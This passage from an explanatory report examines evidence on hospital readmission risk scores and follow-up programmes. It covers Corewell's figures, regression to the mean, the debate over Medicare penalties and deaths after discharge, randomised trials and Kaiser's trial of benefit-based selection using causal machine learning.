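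Much of the difference could come from how Corewell chose and counted patients. Its chart of the programme's results covers "graduates", patients who completed the 30 days without being readmitted. Their readmission rate should therefore be zero, so it is unclear which patients the 7% describes. By September 2022, 1,000 patients with certain kinds of insurance had enrolled and 804 had graduated. If all of the other 196 had been readmitted, the rate among enrolled patients would have been 19.6%, not far below 23%. Some of them probably left for other reasons, so the true rate is likely to be lower, but it cannot be calculated from the published figures.

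Participants also differed from the comparison group from the start. About a quarter of eligible patients did not enrol, and care managers used their own judgement to decide who needed the programme. In April 2022 Corewell stopped enrolling patients in active cancer treatment and those having weight-loss surgery, because they already had other follow-up. Cancer patients often return to hospital, so leaving them out would lower the programme's readmission rate even if the programme had no effect. Rates from May to September 2022 were below 5%.

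Corewell Health also says it cut the overall readmission rate by 50%. By its own figures, high-risk patients accounted for 30% of readmissions. Preventing all of those readmissions would have lowered the overall rate by 30%, and preventing 70% of them would have lowered it by 21%.

A related study in *NEJM Catalyst* covered 20 months and reported savings of $5 million from 200 avoided readmissions, according to *Predictive analytics reduces hospital readmission at Corewell Health, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A 16-point difference among 1,250 patients would produce 200 avoided readmissions, so if Corewell calculated the total this way, it has all the problems described above. Corewell planned to expand the programme from 15 doctors' offices to 45. When new staff joined in May 2023, the programme's readmission rate rose for a time, which Corewell attributed to the new staff learning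 the work.

San Francisco's team also hopes to spread its tools, and has formed a group with other safety-net systems, including Parkland in Dallas and Grady in Atlanta, to share technology at lower cost. Their first joint project is a generative AI tool that works somewhat like a virtual social worker, rather than a readmission score.

### Why readmissions can fall without any help

Hospitals tend to start a readmission programme after a year with a high readmission rate, which is partly due to chance. If a hospital discharges 300 heart-failure patients a year, each with a 25% risk of readmission, chance alone will often move its annual rate by 2 or 3 percentage points. If the rate reaches 29% one year, the managers may start a programme, but the following year's rate will probably be closer to 25% whatever they do, an effect called regression to the mean. Without any programme, about one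 in eight hospitals with this patient volume and risk would see their rate fall by at least 4 points from one year to the next, as San Francisco's did.

San Francisco had the highest readmission rate of the six hospitals compared, and La Crosse had a higher rate than its three comparison hospitals, so both rates were likely to fall somewhat by chance. Chance probably doesn't fully explain San Francisco's high rate, which lasted for more than two years and was, if anything, rising. Zier's comparison in Healthcare Innovation of a peak of about 34% with a low of about 19% is much more vulnerable to chance variation, because the highest and lowest points of any fluctuating rate will be far apart.

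Kaiser's evaluation is less vulnerable to regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme results to be followed by more typical ones. The same score was used to identify high-risk patients before and after the launch, so any such tendency would affect both periods equally.

Other changes that happen at the same time are harder to deal with. The San Francisco and Corewell programmes both ran through the pandemic, when many people avoided hospitals. Comparison hospitals help only with changes that affect them too. If one hospital opens a new clinic or hires a better discharge team in the same month as it launches a score, the comparison will count the effect of that change as part of the score's effect.

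Other patients at the same hospital can be a better comparison group. Amarasingham, Patel and colleagues (2013), in *Allocating Scarce Resources in Real Time to Reduce Heart Failure Readmissions*, studied a large public hospital that used a score to direct intensive help to its highest-risk heart-failure patients. Readmissions fell among heart-failure patients but did not change significantly among patients with pneumonia or heart attacks, who were not in the programme. A hospital-wide improvement would probably have reduced readmissions in all three groups. The hospital also relied largely on existing staff, so the gain more likely came from concentrating their work on fewer patients than from increasing the amount of work. A new heart-failure drug or clinic could also have produced this pattern.

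Another programme, for high-risk older patients, ran from October 2012 to May 2014. Readmissions fell from 21.5% to 19.5% in the target group and stayed at about 21% in a comparison group. The programme enrolled only 58% of the target group, but the readmission figures cover the whole group, which avoids the problem with Corewell's graduates. The relative reduction was 9%, similar to Kaiser's.

Publication bias makes these studies look better as a group than they should, because hospitals whose readmissions fall have a reason to write a paper or enter for an award, while those that see no change usually do neither. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a scoping review from January 2026, found nine studies that reported readmission rates in connection with AI tools. Its examples include 21% fewer readmissions with Jvion's tool and 25% fewer inpatient visits with a nurse-run alert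 system. It also lists a model for which 28.4% of patients returned to hospital or died within 90 days, but that figure describes the patients, not any effect of the model.

Large organisations that routinely evaluate their programmes publish less favourable results. Baecker, Meyers and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure*, followed 26,128 patients at Kaiser's sister organisation in Southern California. Patients who had a home visit within two days or a case manager's call within seven days were no less likely to be readmitted. A clinic visit within seven days was associated with a slightly lower risk, but the programme as a whole made no detectable difference. Medicare paid for community projects that aimed to cut readmissions by 20%, and Evans, Kroeger and colleagues report that few achieved a lasting reduction. The San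 Francisco team cites a meta-analysis of 57 hospital programmes that found no successes in safety-net hospitals.

Not all of these programmes used risk scores, so their results cannot show that scores fail. But they do make it hard to believe the large effects reported in La Crosse and west Michigan. An effect of about one in ten, as at Kaiser, is more plausible.

### Whether a lower readmission rate means safer care

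A readmission rate can fall because patients are doing better or because they die at home. It can also fall if, when patients return, staff keep them in the emergency department or under "observation", which Medicare does not count as an inpatient stay. A programme judged only on readmissions would look successful in all of these cases.

Researchers disagree about whether this has happened under Medicare's penalties, which Congress announced in 2010 and which took effect in October 2012. In 2018, Wadhera and colleagues analysed 8.3 million Medicare hospital stays for heart failure, heart attack and pneumonia between 2005 and 2015. They divided the decade into two periods before the announcement, one between the announcement and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began.

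The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge was already rising, by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods. It then rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by another 0.52 after the penalties began. For pneumonia, the share had barely changed before the announcement, then rose by 0.26 points after it and by another 0.44 after the penalties began. Deaths after heart attacks did not increase. Most of the extra deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed.

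Khera and colleagues, also in 2018, examined much the same patients month by month and reached a different conclusion. The share of heart failure patients who died after discharge rose from 7.4% in 2006 to 9.2% in 2014, but the rise began years before the law, and they found that it did not speed up when Congress announced the penalties or when they took effect. If the penalties had caused the deaths, the rise should have sped up at one of those dates.

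The two teams agree that deaths after discharge increased, but they disagree about how to project the earlier trend. Small differences in that projection matter because the effect in question is about a quarter of a percentage point. There is also no good control group, because the penalties applied to nearly all large hospitals at once. Researchers therefore can't compare early and late starters, as they could at Kaiser.

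Changes in where patients die further complicate the count. Khera and colleagues report that deaths in hospital from heart failure fell from 4.3% to 3.5% over the same years. If a dying patient goes home to hospice care on day eight instead of staying in hospital, the death is counted as occurring after discharge, even though nobody has been harmed. This cannot explain the whole increase, because the two rates combined still rose from about 11.4% to 12.4%. Some of the remaining increase may have arisen because hospitals treated more of the milder cases without admitting them, so the patients they did admit were sicker.

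Wadhera and colleagues also counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, wherever the patient died. On that measure, none of the three conditions showed a significant increase linked to the start of the penalties. This is the strongest evidence in their study against the penalties having caused deaths. It is not conclusive, because the measure includes deaths in the first days of a hospital stay, which a readmission policy could hardly affect and which make a small effect harder to detect.

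Other work suggests that the penalties had no overall effect on deaths. Dharmarajan and colleagues found in 2017 that hospitals whose readmissions fell most tended to have slightly better trends in deaths after discharge. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in 2018 that the penalties had reduced readmissions without raising mortality.

Researchers have also questioned the benefits. In 2019, Ody and colleagues estimated that about half of the apparent fall in readmissions came from a change in billing rules. The change let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient, which made patients look sicker and lowered the risk-adjusted rates. The same year, Wadhera and colleagues reported that total returns to hospital within 30 days were rising even as readmissions fell, because emergency department visits and observation stays had increased.

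Penalties and follow-up programmes work differently, so evidence about one does not apply directly to the other. A penalty gives a hospital a reason to avoid readmitting a patient, while a case manager who phones every week may notice that the patient needs to come back. Kaiser's results are consistent with follow-up helping patients in this way. Readmissions fell, and the interval for deaths excluded an increase of more than about 4% in the odds. San Francisco also counted deaths but had no comparison group. La Crosse and Corewell reported only readmissions, so their results would not show a rise in deaths.

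## Randomised trials of help for high-risk patients

When high-risk patients are randomly assigned to get help or not, a mild winter or regression to the mean should affect both groups equally, so neither can be mistaken for an effect of the programme. Several teams have run such trials, and most found no statistically significant fall in readmissions. However, their combined results are consistent with a small benefit, about the size of the one Kaiser Permanente measured.

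### Four trials that used a score

*Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* (Donzé, John and colleagues, 2023) reports on TARGET-READ, a trial that ran at four Swiss teaching hospitals from April 2018 to January 2020. It enrolled medical patients who scored 4 points or more on a simplified, six-item version of the HOSPITAL score. For half of them, nurses checked their medication lists, spent 15 minutes teaching them about their illnesses, planned a visit to their own doctor within a week, and phoned them around days 3 and 14. The control group had usual care, which did not routinely include any of these steps.

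The nurses delivered nearly everything they had planned. They checked medication lists for 98% of patients and reached more than 90% at each call. But 21% of the patients who got the help were readmitted or died within 30 days, compared with 19% of the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.5 percentage points lower with the help to 5.9 points higher. That practically rules out the 25% relative reduction the trial was designed to detect, but not a 10% relative reduction (about 2 points). At each call, the nurses told about three in ten patients to see a doctor about new or worsening symptoms. This may have led to some extra admissions, though the trial cannot show whether it did.

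The Singapore trial, reported in *Transitional care for the highest risk patients* (Lee, Low and colleagues, 2015), enrolled sicker patients, who had at least two unscheduled admissions in the previous 90 days and a LACE score of 10 or more. The three-month programme included a call within 72 hours of discharge, a home visit within two weeks, weekly calls after that and urgent clinic appointments for anyone who got worse. The 30-day readmission rate was 5 percentage points lower with the programme, but the confidence interval runs from 11.2 points lower to 1.3 higher. Lee and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it was too small to confirm one of 5.

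*Effect of a postdischarge virtual ward on readmission or death* (Dhalla, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) reports a Toronto trial of a "virtual ward", in which a hospital-style team looks after patients at home. Patients needed a LACE score of 10 or more to take part. The team met daily to plan their care and saw or phoned them for several weeks. The rate of readmission or death within 30 days was 3.4 percentage points lower than with usual care (confidence interval 0.3 higher to 7.2 lower). According to Medical Xpress (2014), the researchers concluded that any benefit had not lasted to 90 days and that, given the programme's cost per patient, a ward like theirs was very unlikely to be an efficient use of money.

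AIRTIGHT was the only one of the four trials to use machine learning. *Aiming to Improve Readmissions Through InteGrated Hospital Transitions (AIRTIGHT)* (McWilliams, Roberge and colleagues, 2016) sets out the plan for the trial at two hospitals in Charlotte, North Carolina. A neural network with 71 inputs recalculated each patient's risk every one to four hours. Patients were eligible if, in their first 72 hours, their score reached a level previously associated with a readmission rate above 20%. For 30 days after discharge, the help group could call on doctors, pharmacists, social workers and paramedics who made home visits. Only a quarter of the group took part. A third left hospital before staff could reach them, and many who declined preferred to see their own doctor or worried about travelling.

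| Trial | Patients | Outcome within 30 days | With help | Usual care | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET-READ | 1,386 | Readmission or death | 21% | 19% | 1.09 (0.88–1.34) |
| Singapore | 827 | Readmission | 28.5% | 33.4% | 0.85 (0.69–1.05) |
| Toronto | 1,923 | Readmission or death | 21.2% | 24.6% | 0.86 (0.73–1.02) |
| AIRTIGHT | 1,876 | Readmission or observation stay | 15.2% | 16.3% | 0.93 (0.76–1.15) |

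The relative risks for TARGET-READ and Toronto were calculated from the numbers of patients. A relative risk of 0.90 means 10% fewer events than with usual care.

None of the four results is statistically significant by itself. An average weighted towards the more precise trials is 0.92, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.01. This calculation is rough, because the trials counted slightly different outcomes and offered different help, but it is consistent with Kaiser's estimate of just under one readmission in ten prevented, and also with no effect. It is not consistent with the reductions of a quarter or more that some single hospitals have reported.

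These trials were too small to detect a relative reduction of one-tenth in readmissions. McWilliams and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,230 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 14%, then added more to allow for people who would not take part. Detecting a fall from 20% to 18% would take about 12,000 patients, roughly twice the combined enrolment of all four trials.

### Two trials that used patients' histories

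In Camden, New Jersey, a local coalition of health organisations became well known for "hotspotting", finding the people who use hospitals most and giving them intensive help. Finkelstein and colleagues published a randomised trial of the programme in 2020. Patients were eligible if they had at least two hospital stays in six months, at least two chronic conditions and complicated social or medical needs. The coalition's nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients in the programme at home and went with them to appointments.

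The trial enrolled 800 patients. Within 180 days, 62.3% of those offered the programme were readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the others. The adjusted difference was 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from 6.0 points lower to 7.6 points higher. Both groups had far fewer admissions after enrolling than before, so without a control group the programme would have appeared to reduce admissions greatly.

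The programme was hard to deliver. According to *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*, 95% of patients engaged with it, but fewer than 30% had the planned home visit and doctor's appointment after discharge. Some patients lacked stable housing or a phone, and doctors had few appointments to offer.

Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago chose patients because they had no regular source of care they trusted, not because of their predicted risk. In *Effects of a transitional care practice for a vulnerable population*, Liss, Ackermann and colleagues randomly assigned 490 of these patients to a clinic across the street and 164 to help booking an ordinary primary care appointment. The patients were 44 years old on average, much younger than in the other trials, and more than half were homeless or lived in very poor areas. At the clinic, doctors, social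 workers and pharmacists dealt with problems such as missing insurance and complicated prescriptions, then passed each patient on to a permanent doctor.

The primary outcome was death or any return to hospital within 90 days, including emergency visits. The relative risk was 0.91 (0.74–1.13), so the trial found no clear effect on this outcome. But over 180 days, 15.0% of the clinic group had an inpatient admission, compared with 23.1% of the comparison group, a relative risk of 0.65 (0.47–0.89). This was one of many secondary outcomes, the comparison group was small, and the records missed admissions to hospitals elsewhere in the city. A larger trial would therefore be a better next step than immediately adopting the clinic elsewhere. There was no significant difference at 30 days, so a trial that stopped then would have missed the effect, if it is real.

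### Patients who never take part

In AIRTIGHT, 10.6% of patients who took part were readmitted, compared with 16.3% of the whole usual-care group. A hospital without a trial might report this difference as a 35% reduction.

That comparison is flawed partly because the usual-care group includes patients who would not have taken part if offered help. In the group that was offered help, those who did not take part returned at a rate of about 16.7%. Because the offer was made at random, the usual-care group should contain the same share of such patients, returning at about the same rate. For the whole usual-care group to average 16.3%, those who would have taken part must have returned at a rate of about 15%. The 10.6% rate should therefore be compared with about 15%, not 16.3%.

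That effect still looks useful but is very uncertain. The AIRTIGHT team's formal version of this calculation gives a reduction of 4.0 points among participants, with an interval from a 17.0-point reduction to a 9.1-point increase. Timing is also a problem, because a patient counted as a participant only after a visit with the programme's medical staff. Someone readmitted on day 2, before that visit, counted as a non-participant.

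A similar reanalysis of the Camden trial, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), found that greater participation was associated with lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days. Several of the researchers worked for the coalition that ran the programme, and any analysis of this kind has to estimate which control patients would have engaged. The programme may help patients who can be reached. But a hospital deciding whether to pay for a programme has to budget for everyone its score flags, including those it cannot reach, so the comparison of whole groups is the relevant one for that decision.

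### Why the pooled estimates are larger

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, have usually been more encouraging. *Multi-Year Retrospective Analysis of Mortality and Readmissions Correlated with STOPP/START* reports that Leppin and colleagues pooled 42 trials in 2014 and found a relative risk of readmission within 30 days of 0.82 (0.73–0.91). This 18% reduction is about twice the average reduction in the four score-based trials.

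A more recent pooled estimate is similar. *Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions* (Pattar, Ackroyd and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 trials of help that worked at least partly through the electronic record, such as remote monitoring and alerts. Patients given this help had 17% lower odds of readmission (odds ratio 0.83, 0.70–0.99). If one patient in five would otherwise be readmitted, this means about 14% fewer readmissions.

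The 17% average reduction in the odds of readmission isn't a forecast for any one hospital, because the effect varied widely between programmes. Pattar and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. The odds ratio ranged from 0.34 to 2.06, so the next programme might cut the odds of readmission by two-thirds or double them.

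This average also gives small trials far more weight than their share of the patients, because results vary so much between trials. One trial supplied 144,868 of the 181,392 patients, or about 80%. Small trials are more prone to publication bias, which would make the average too favourable.

Leppin and colleagues found that trials published before 2002 reported effects 1.6 times as large as those in later trials. One likely reason is that usual care has improved and now includes some of what new programmes offer. For example, *Pharmacist-Led Discharge Care to Reduce Postdischarge Health Care Utilization* (Pevnick, Kennelty and colleagues, 2026) tested a pharmacist's review, teaching and follow-up call across 6,478 hospital stays. Staff aimed to take a careful medication history from patients in both groups, and about 30% of the usual-care group also had their discharge prescriptions checked.

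That trial selected patients aged 55 or over who took at least ten long-term medicines or three high-risk ones. Within 30 days, 25.6% of the pharmacist group and 26.4% of the usual-care group had an unplanned return to hospital or an emergency department. The difference was 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from 3.5 points lower to 1.7 points higher in the pharmacist group. Pevnick and colleagues note that their relative risk of 0.97 is compatible with the 0.93 (0.89–0.98) in a 2023 Cochrane review of medication reviews in hospital. Both relative risks are much closer to 1 than the older pooled figure.

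Reviewers disagree about whether more intensive help works better. In the 2014 analysis, programmes with at least five components had a relative risk of 0.63, compared with 0.91 for the rest. Pattar and colleagues found the reverse, with odds ratios of 0.95 for three or more components and 0.72 for fewer, though the difference could be due to chance. *Transitional Care Interventions From Hospital to Community to Reduce Health Care Use*, a 2023 analysis, also favoured simple programmes, with an odds ratio of 0.45 over 180 days, compared with 0.78 for the most complex. The level of complexity was not randomised in these comparisons, and hospitals may build their most complex programmes for the sickest patients, whose readmissions are hardest to prevent.

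The choice of patients could explain some of the remaining gap. Most of the pooled trials did not use a score to find high-risk patients, and many covered a single illness, often heart failure. Lee and colleagues suggest that programmes like theirs might work better for patients at medium or low risk. However, Leppin and colleagues found similar effects across patient groups.

Pooled estimates for similar programmes can come close to the four trials' average. *Assessing the impact of intermediate care interventions on healthcare and patient-related outcomes*, a 2025 overview of reviews, cites a relative risk of 0.91 (0.85–0.98) for virtual wards. It also cites 0.72 for telephone-based help, which is hard to reconcile with TARGET-READ.

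Some recent trials found an effect. Carter, Hassan and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Community Health Workers on 30-Day Hospital Readmissions*, assigned community health workers to half of 550 patients in Boston, and significantly fewer patients in that half were readmitted than in the other. A later analysis found the benefit in patients who went from hospital to short-term rehabilitation, but not in those who went straight home. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so its result needs to be tested in another trial.

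Pevnick and colleagues planned their subgroup analysis in advance. Among patients who had trouble understanding or keeping to their medicines, 18.3% of the pharmacist group returned to the same hospital, compared with 28.8% of the usual-care group. This is the most promising subgroup result among these trials, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Staff spent more time with patients in the pharmacist group and assessed their understanding more often, so the subgroup included 349 patients who had the help and only 240 who did not. The extra patients may have been easier cases.

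### Benefits that readmission rates miss

A programme can protect patients without keeping them out of hospital. *The Effects of a Multifaceted Intervention to Improve Care Transitions* (2020) reports a trial in Boston with 1,679 patients from 17 primary care practices. The practices belonged to an accountable care organisation, a group of doctors and hospitals that takes joint responsibility for its patients' care. The trial did not select patients by risk. Practices switched to the programme at different times. The programme included a pharmacist's check of medicines, a named person to coordinate the discharge, phone calls and an early appointment.

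The main outcome was adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care rather than by the illness, such as bleeding from too much blood thinner. Two doctors who did not know which patients had been in the programme judged each case. Patients in the programme had 18 adverse events per 100 patients, compared with 23 per 100 without it, and after statistical adjustment the rate was 45% lower with the programme (ratio 0.55, 0.35–0.84). Readmissions did not change.

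The unadjusted fall, from 23 to 18, is only 22%. A trial like this needs some adjustment, because later patients were more likely to be in the programme and other things may also have changed over time. But adjustment doubled the effect, so the 45% depends heavily on the statistical model and is less certain than its interval suggests.

A programme could prevent five adverse events per 100 patients without visibly changing the readmission rate. If one adverse event in ten leads to a readmission, preventing five per 100 patients lowers the readmission rate by half a percentage point. A trial would need about 160,000 patients to detect a fall from 15% to 14.5%. A hospital that looked only at its readmission rate would conclude that the programme had failed and might close it.

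Other trials have found similar patterns. In British Columbia, nurses phoned discharged patients, most of whom LACE had identified as high-risk. Du, Anada and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, report fewer emergency visits soon afterwards but no change in readmissions. Assignment was only partly random, so this evidence is weaker than that from a fully randomised trial. In Singapore, patients in the programme reported less anxiety and greater satisfaction with every part of their care surveyed, but the interviewers knew who had been in the programme. Donzé and colleagues found no such gain in satisfaction.

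In AIRTIGHT, 15.5% of readmitted patients in the help group needed intensive care, compared with 26.8% in the usual-care group. These were about 2.4% and 4.4% of all patients in each group. The programme may have sent people back to hospital before they became dangerously ill, which would be a benefit even though each readmission is counted as a failure. However, the difference in intensive care was one of several secondary results, and the trial's team warns that it could be due to chance.

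### Testing the help and testing the score

The trials that used a risk score applied it before randomisation, so every patient in both groups had been flagged. In AIRTIGHT, for example, the control patients had also crossed the neural network's threshold. These trials therefore test whether the help works for flagged patients, but don't compare them with patients chosen in another way. Kaiser's later trial also randomised the help, among lower-risk patients chosen because they were expected to benefit.

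These trials cannot show how well a score selects patients. The disappointing results do not show that LACE or HOSPITAL selected the wrong patients, because even a perfect score cannot prevent readmissions if the help does nothing. A successful trial would not show that the score had selected the right patients either, because the same nurses might have prevented just as many readmissions among patients picked by ward staff or at random.

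A planned trial in Maryland had the same limit. The *UM CRMC RecuR Score Pilot*, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore, was to use RecuR, a machine-learning score with an AUC of 0.83, to find high-risk patients at a community hospital with about 100 beds. Every patient would have had teaching, help with appointments and weekly calls for a month. Half would also have had extra lessons on an iPad, a discussion of their risk at the daily team meeting, and home health care. The registry lists the trial as withdrawn, with no participants and no reason given.

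The trial's planners thought earlier programmes had failed partly because hospitals had not sorted patients well enough by risk. Their design could not have tested that idea. The trial would have used RecuR to select patients for both groups, so a good result could have come from the home care alone.

To test a score, a hospital would have to randomise the way it chooses patients. It could randomly divide discharged patients into two pools and give each pool the same programme, staff and number of places. In one pool the places would go to the patients with the highest scores, and in the other doctors and nurses would choose patients without seeing the scores. The hospital would then compare readmissions and deaths among all the patients in each pool, including those who got no help. Comparing only the patients who got help would favour whichever method picked healthier ones.

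This trial would have to be enormous. Suppose each pool has 100 places per 1,000 discharges and the help prevents one readmission in ten. If patients picked by the score have an average risk of 40% and those picked by clinicians have an average risk of 30%, the help would prevent four readmissions per 1,000 discharges with the score and three with clinicians. With about 15% of all patients readmitted, detecting that difference would take nearly four million discharges. The evaluation at Kaiser's 21 hospitals included about 410,000 discharges after the launch.

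A smaller trial could randomise only the patients on whom the score and the clinicians disagree. Both methods would rank every patient. Patients on both lists would get help, and those on only one list would be randomly assigned to get it or not. The researchers would then check whether the help prevented more readmissions among patients picked only by the score or among those picked only by the clinicians. If the lists shared half their names, and these two groups had average risks of 35% and 15%, the trial would need to randomise about 54,000 patients from 540,000 discharges. That is far larger than any trial in this field, but a big health system could do it in a few years. It would also mean withholding help from half of the randomised patients.

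No trial of either kind appears to have been published for a readmission score. Michigan Medicine's random allocation of follow-up calls let researchers compare how well Epic's model and LACE predicted readmission, but not which of them led to fewer readmissions when staff acted on it. The nearest published example is from general practice, where Snooks and colleagues (2019) gave 32 practices in Wales, in random order, a tool that predicts emergency admissions. Emergency admissions rose slightly once practices had the tool. The trial compared having a score with not having one and did not give practices a fixed programme of extra help, so it does not show whether using a score is a better way to select patients than clinicians' judgement when the same nurses are available.

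## Choosing patients by predicted benefit instead of risk

The better evaluations suggest that follow-up programmes prevent about one readmission in ten, at best, among the patients a risk score flags. Some of these patients may benefit a great deal and others not at all. A hospital that could tell them apart could prevent more readmissions with the same nurses. A few health systems have tried to do this with scores that rank patients by predicted benefit, which researchers sometimes call "impactability".

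### Why high risk may not mean high benefit

A benefit score estimates the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

CATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the help and Y(0) is the same patient's outcome without it, where 1 is a readmission and 0 is none. X is what the hospital knows about the patient, such as age, diagnoses and blood tests, and E[…] is the average over all patients whose facts have the values x. A negative CATE means the help lowers the risk of readmission. A risk score estimates only E[Y(0) | X = x], the chance of readmission without help.

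In the example from Marafino and colleagues, the help lowers one patient's readmission risk from 60% to 50% and another's from 30% to 10%, so their CATEs are −0.10 and −0.20. A programme with 100 places would prevent 10 readmissions if it enrolled patients like the first, and 20 if it enrolled patients like the second.

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) describes a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose predicted costs are high but whom a care manager cannot yet help, and a cancer patient whose specialist centre already coordinates all their care. Someone who has just started insulin, or who cannot get a prescription because of an insurance problem, may be at lower risk but gain much more from a care manager's call.

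Still, risk can be a good guide to benefit. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) describes a simple model in which people with the same baseline risk benefit equally and those at middling risk benefit most. Suppose the help multiplies every patient's odds of readmission by 0.91, the figure from Kaiser's main evaluation. Risk then falls by 0.8 percentage points for a patient at 10%, 1.9 for one at 30%, 2.4 for one at 50% and 1.6 for one at 80%. Few patients leave hospital with a risk above 50%, so ranking by risk would also rank nearly everyone correctly by benefit. A patient at 60% would benefit less than one at 30% only if the help reduced the sicker patient's odds by a smaller proportion.

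That may or may not be true of a given programme. In *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (2024), a tutorial about soldiers at risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, ranking people by predicted risk and ranking them by estimated benefit performed almost identically, scoring 0.065 and 0.063 respectively on a measure of how well a ranking finds the people who gain most.

### Two ways to estimate benefit

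Nobody can observe the benefit for a single patient, because a patient either gets the calls or doesn't. Researchers have to estimate it by comparing patients who got the calls with similar patients who didn't.

The T-learner estimates benefit with two ordinary prediction models (the T stands for "two"). The analyst trains one on patients who had the help and the other on patients who did not, then uses both to predict each new patient's risk. If the predicted risk is 17% without help and 13% with it, the predicted benefit is 4 percentage points. The method is easy to follow, but the predicted benefit combines the errors of both models. If each model is typically off by 2 points, and their errors are unrelated, the estimate is typically off by nearly 3 points, which is most of the benefit in this example.

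A causal forest estimates the difference directly, using many decision trees that repeatedly split patients into smaller groups by facts such as age or a blood result. In an ordinary tree, the splits are chosen to separate patients who return from those who do not, while in a causal tree they are chosen to separate patients whom the help affected a lot from those it affected little. Within each final group, the program subtracts the readmission rate of patients without help from the rate of patients with it. If 12 of 100 helped patients returned and 17 of 100 others did, the estimate for that group is −5 percentage points. The program chooses the splits with one set of patients and estimates the effects with another, so that a chance pattern that influenced the splits does not also distort the estimates. Marafino and colleagues averaged 8,000 such trees.

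With records from ordinary care, both methods depend on two assumptions. The first, "unconfoundedness", is that among patients who look alike in the data, nothing else that affects readmission also decided who got help. A nurse who enrols the patients who seem frightened and alone breaks this assumption if the record contains neither fact. The second, "overlap", is that every kind of patient had some chance of getting the help and some chance of going without. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* that a more flexible algorithm does not make either assumption true.

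### Kaiser's projection

Kaiser Permanente Northern California had unusually good data for predicting benefit because it had risk scores for patients discharged both before and after the launch of its Transitions Program. In *Predicting preventable hospital readmissions with causal machine learning*, Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) trained a causal forest on discharges up to the end of 2017 and used it to predict the program's benefit for every patient discharged in 2018.

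The predicted benefit was largest for patients whose risk was about 15% to 35% and shrank towards zero above that. The team compared the existing rule with rules that enrol the patients with the largest predicted benefit in each band of risk. The last column of the table below is a rough calculation from the readmission rates in the same records.

| Who gets the programme | Patients a year | Readmissions prevented | Number needed to treat | Share of these patients' readmissions prevented |
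|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 25% or more | 39,985 | 1,210 | 33 | 11% |
| Top 10% by predicted benefit | 18,993 | 1,461 | 13 | 62% |
| Top 20% | 39,648 | 2,478 | 16 | 50% |
| Top 50% | 102,534 | 4,458 | 23 | 35% |

Enrolling the 20% of patients with the highest predicted benefit is projected to double the number of readmissions prevented each year, from 1,210 to 2,478, with about as many patients as the existing programme. The headline figure of 4,458, "nearly four times as many" as the existing programme prevents, requires two and a half times as many enrolments. Expanding from the top 20% to the top 50% would add 62,886 patients and prevent 1,980 more readmissions, or one for every 32 added patients, which is hardly better than the existing rule.

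Even the doubling is hard to believe. It would mean that a month of phone calls, which prevents about one in nine readmissions among high-risk patients, prevents half of all readmissions among patients chosen by predicted benefit. Some patients may respond that well, but such a large figure has two other explanations.

Noise is one possible explanation for the size of the projected benefit. Suppose the programme lowered everyone's risk by 2 points, and the estimates scattered around that figure with a standard deviation of 3 points. The fifth of patients with the largest estimates would have an average predicted benefit of about 6 points, close to the 6.3 in Kaiser's projection, but their real benefit would still be 2. Marafino and colleagues checked for this by predicting each patient's benefit using only trees trained without that patient's data. Predicted and actual effects rose together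 almost one for one (a slope of 1.06, where 1 is ideal). This counts against pure noise, but the test relies on the same two assumptions as the forest.

The other explanation is that overlap fails. About 80% of the patients chosen by predicted benefit would have had a risk below 25%, and Kaiser had assigned no such patients to the programme. Marafino and colleagues argue that no single fact determines the risk score, so the forest can still estimate the benefit for a lower-risk patient from enrolled patients who are similar in other ways. That is reasonable for a patient with a risk of 22%, who may closely resemble one at 27%, but a patient at 8% has few close matches among those enrolled.

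The team's other check does not cover these patients, because it used only patients who had the programme, all of whom were above the threshold. The forest's estimates for that group add up to 1,246 prevented readmissions, close to the 1,210 from a separate analysis.

### The randomised trial

Kaiser then tested the idea in a randomised trial, which few developers of such scores have done. Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*. They used a new T-learner, the Predicted Benefit Intervention score, whose two models are both logistic regressions.

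According to *Causal ML guides lower risk care outreach*, a trade-press account of the trial, Kaiser screened 52,754 patients at 19 hospitals between May and December 2022. Patients were eligible if their readmission risk was below 25% and their benefit score was above a cut-off that each hospital set according to its staff's capacity. The record system randomly assigned 9,959 of the 17,141 eligible patients to either usual care or the same month of calls, medication checks and appointments that high-risk patients received. Patients in the programme group had a median age of 61 and a median predicted risk of 13.1%.

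| | Usual care | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,057 | 4,902 |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 415 (8.2%) | 378 (7.7%) |
| Recorded deaths | 3 | 1 |

The risk ratio for readmission was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.07), so the trial did not establish a benefit, though it could easily have missed a small one. The readmission rate was half a percentage point lower with the programme, and the patient counts give an interval from about 1.6 points lower to 0.6 points higher.

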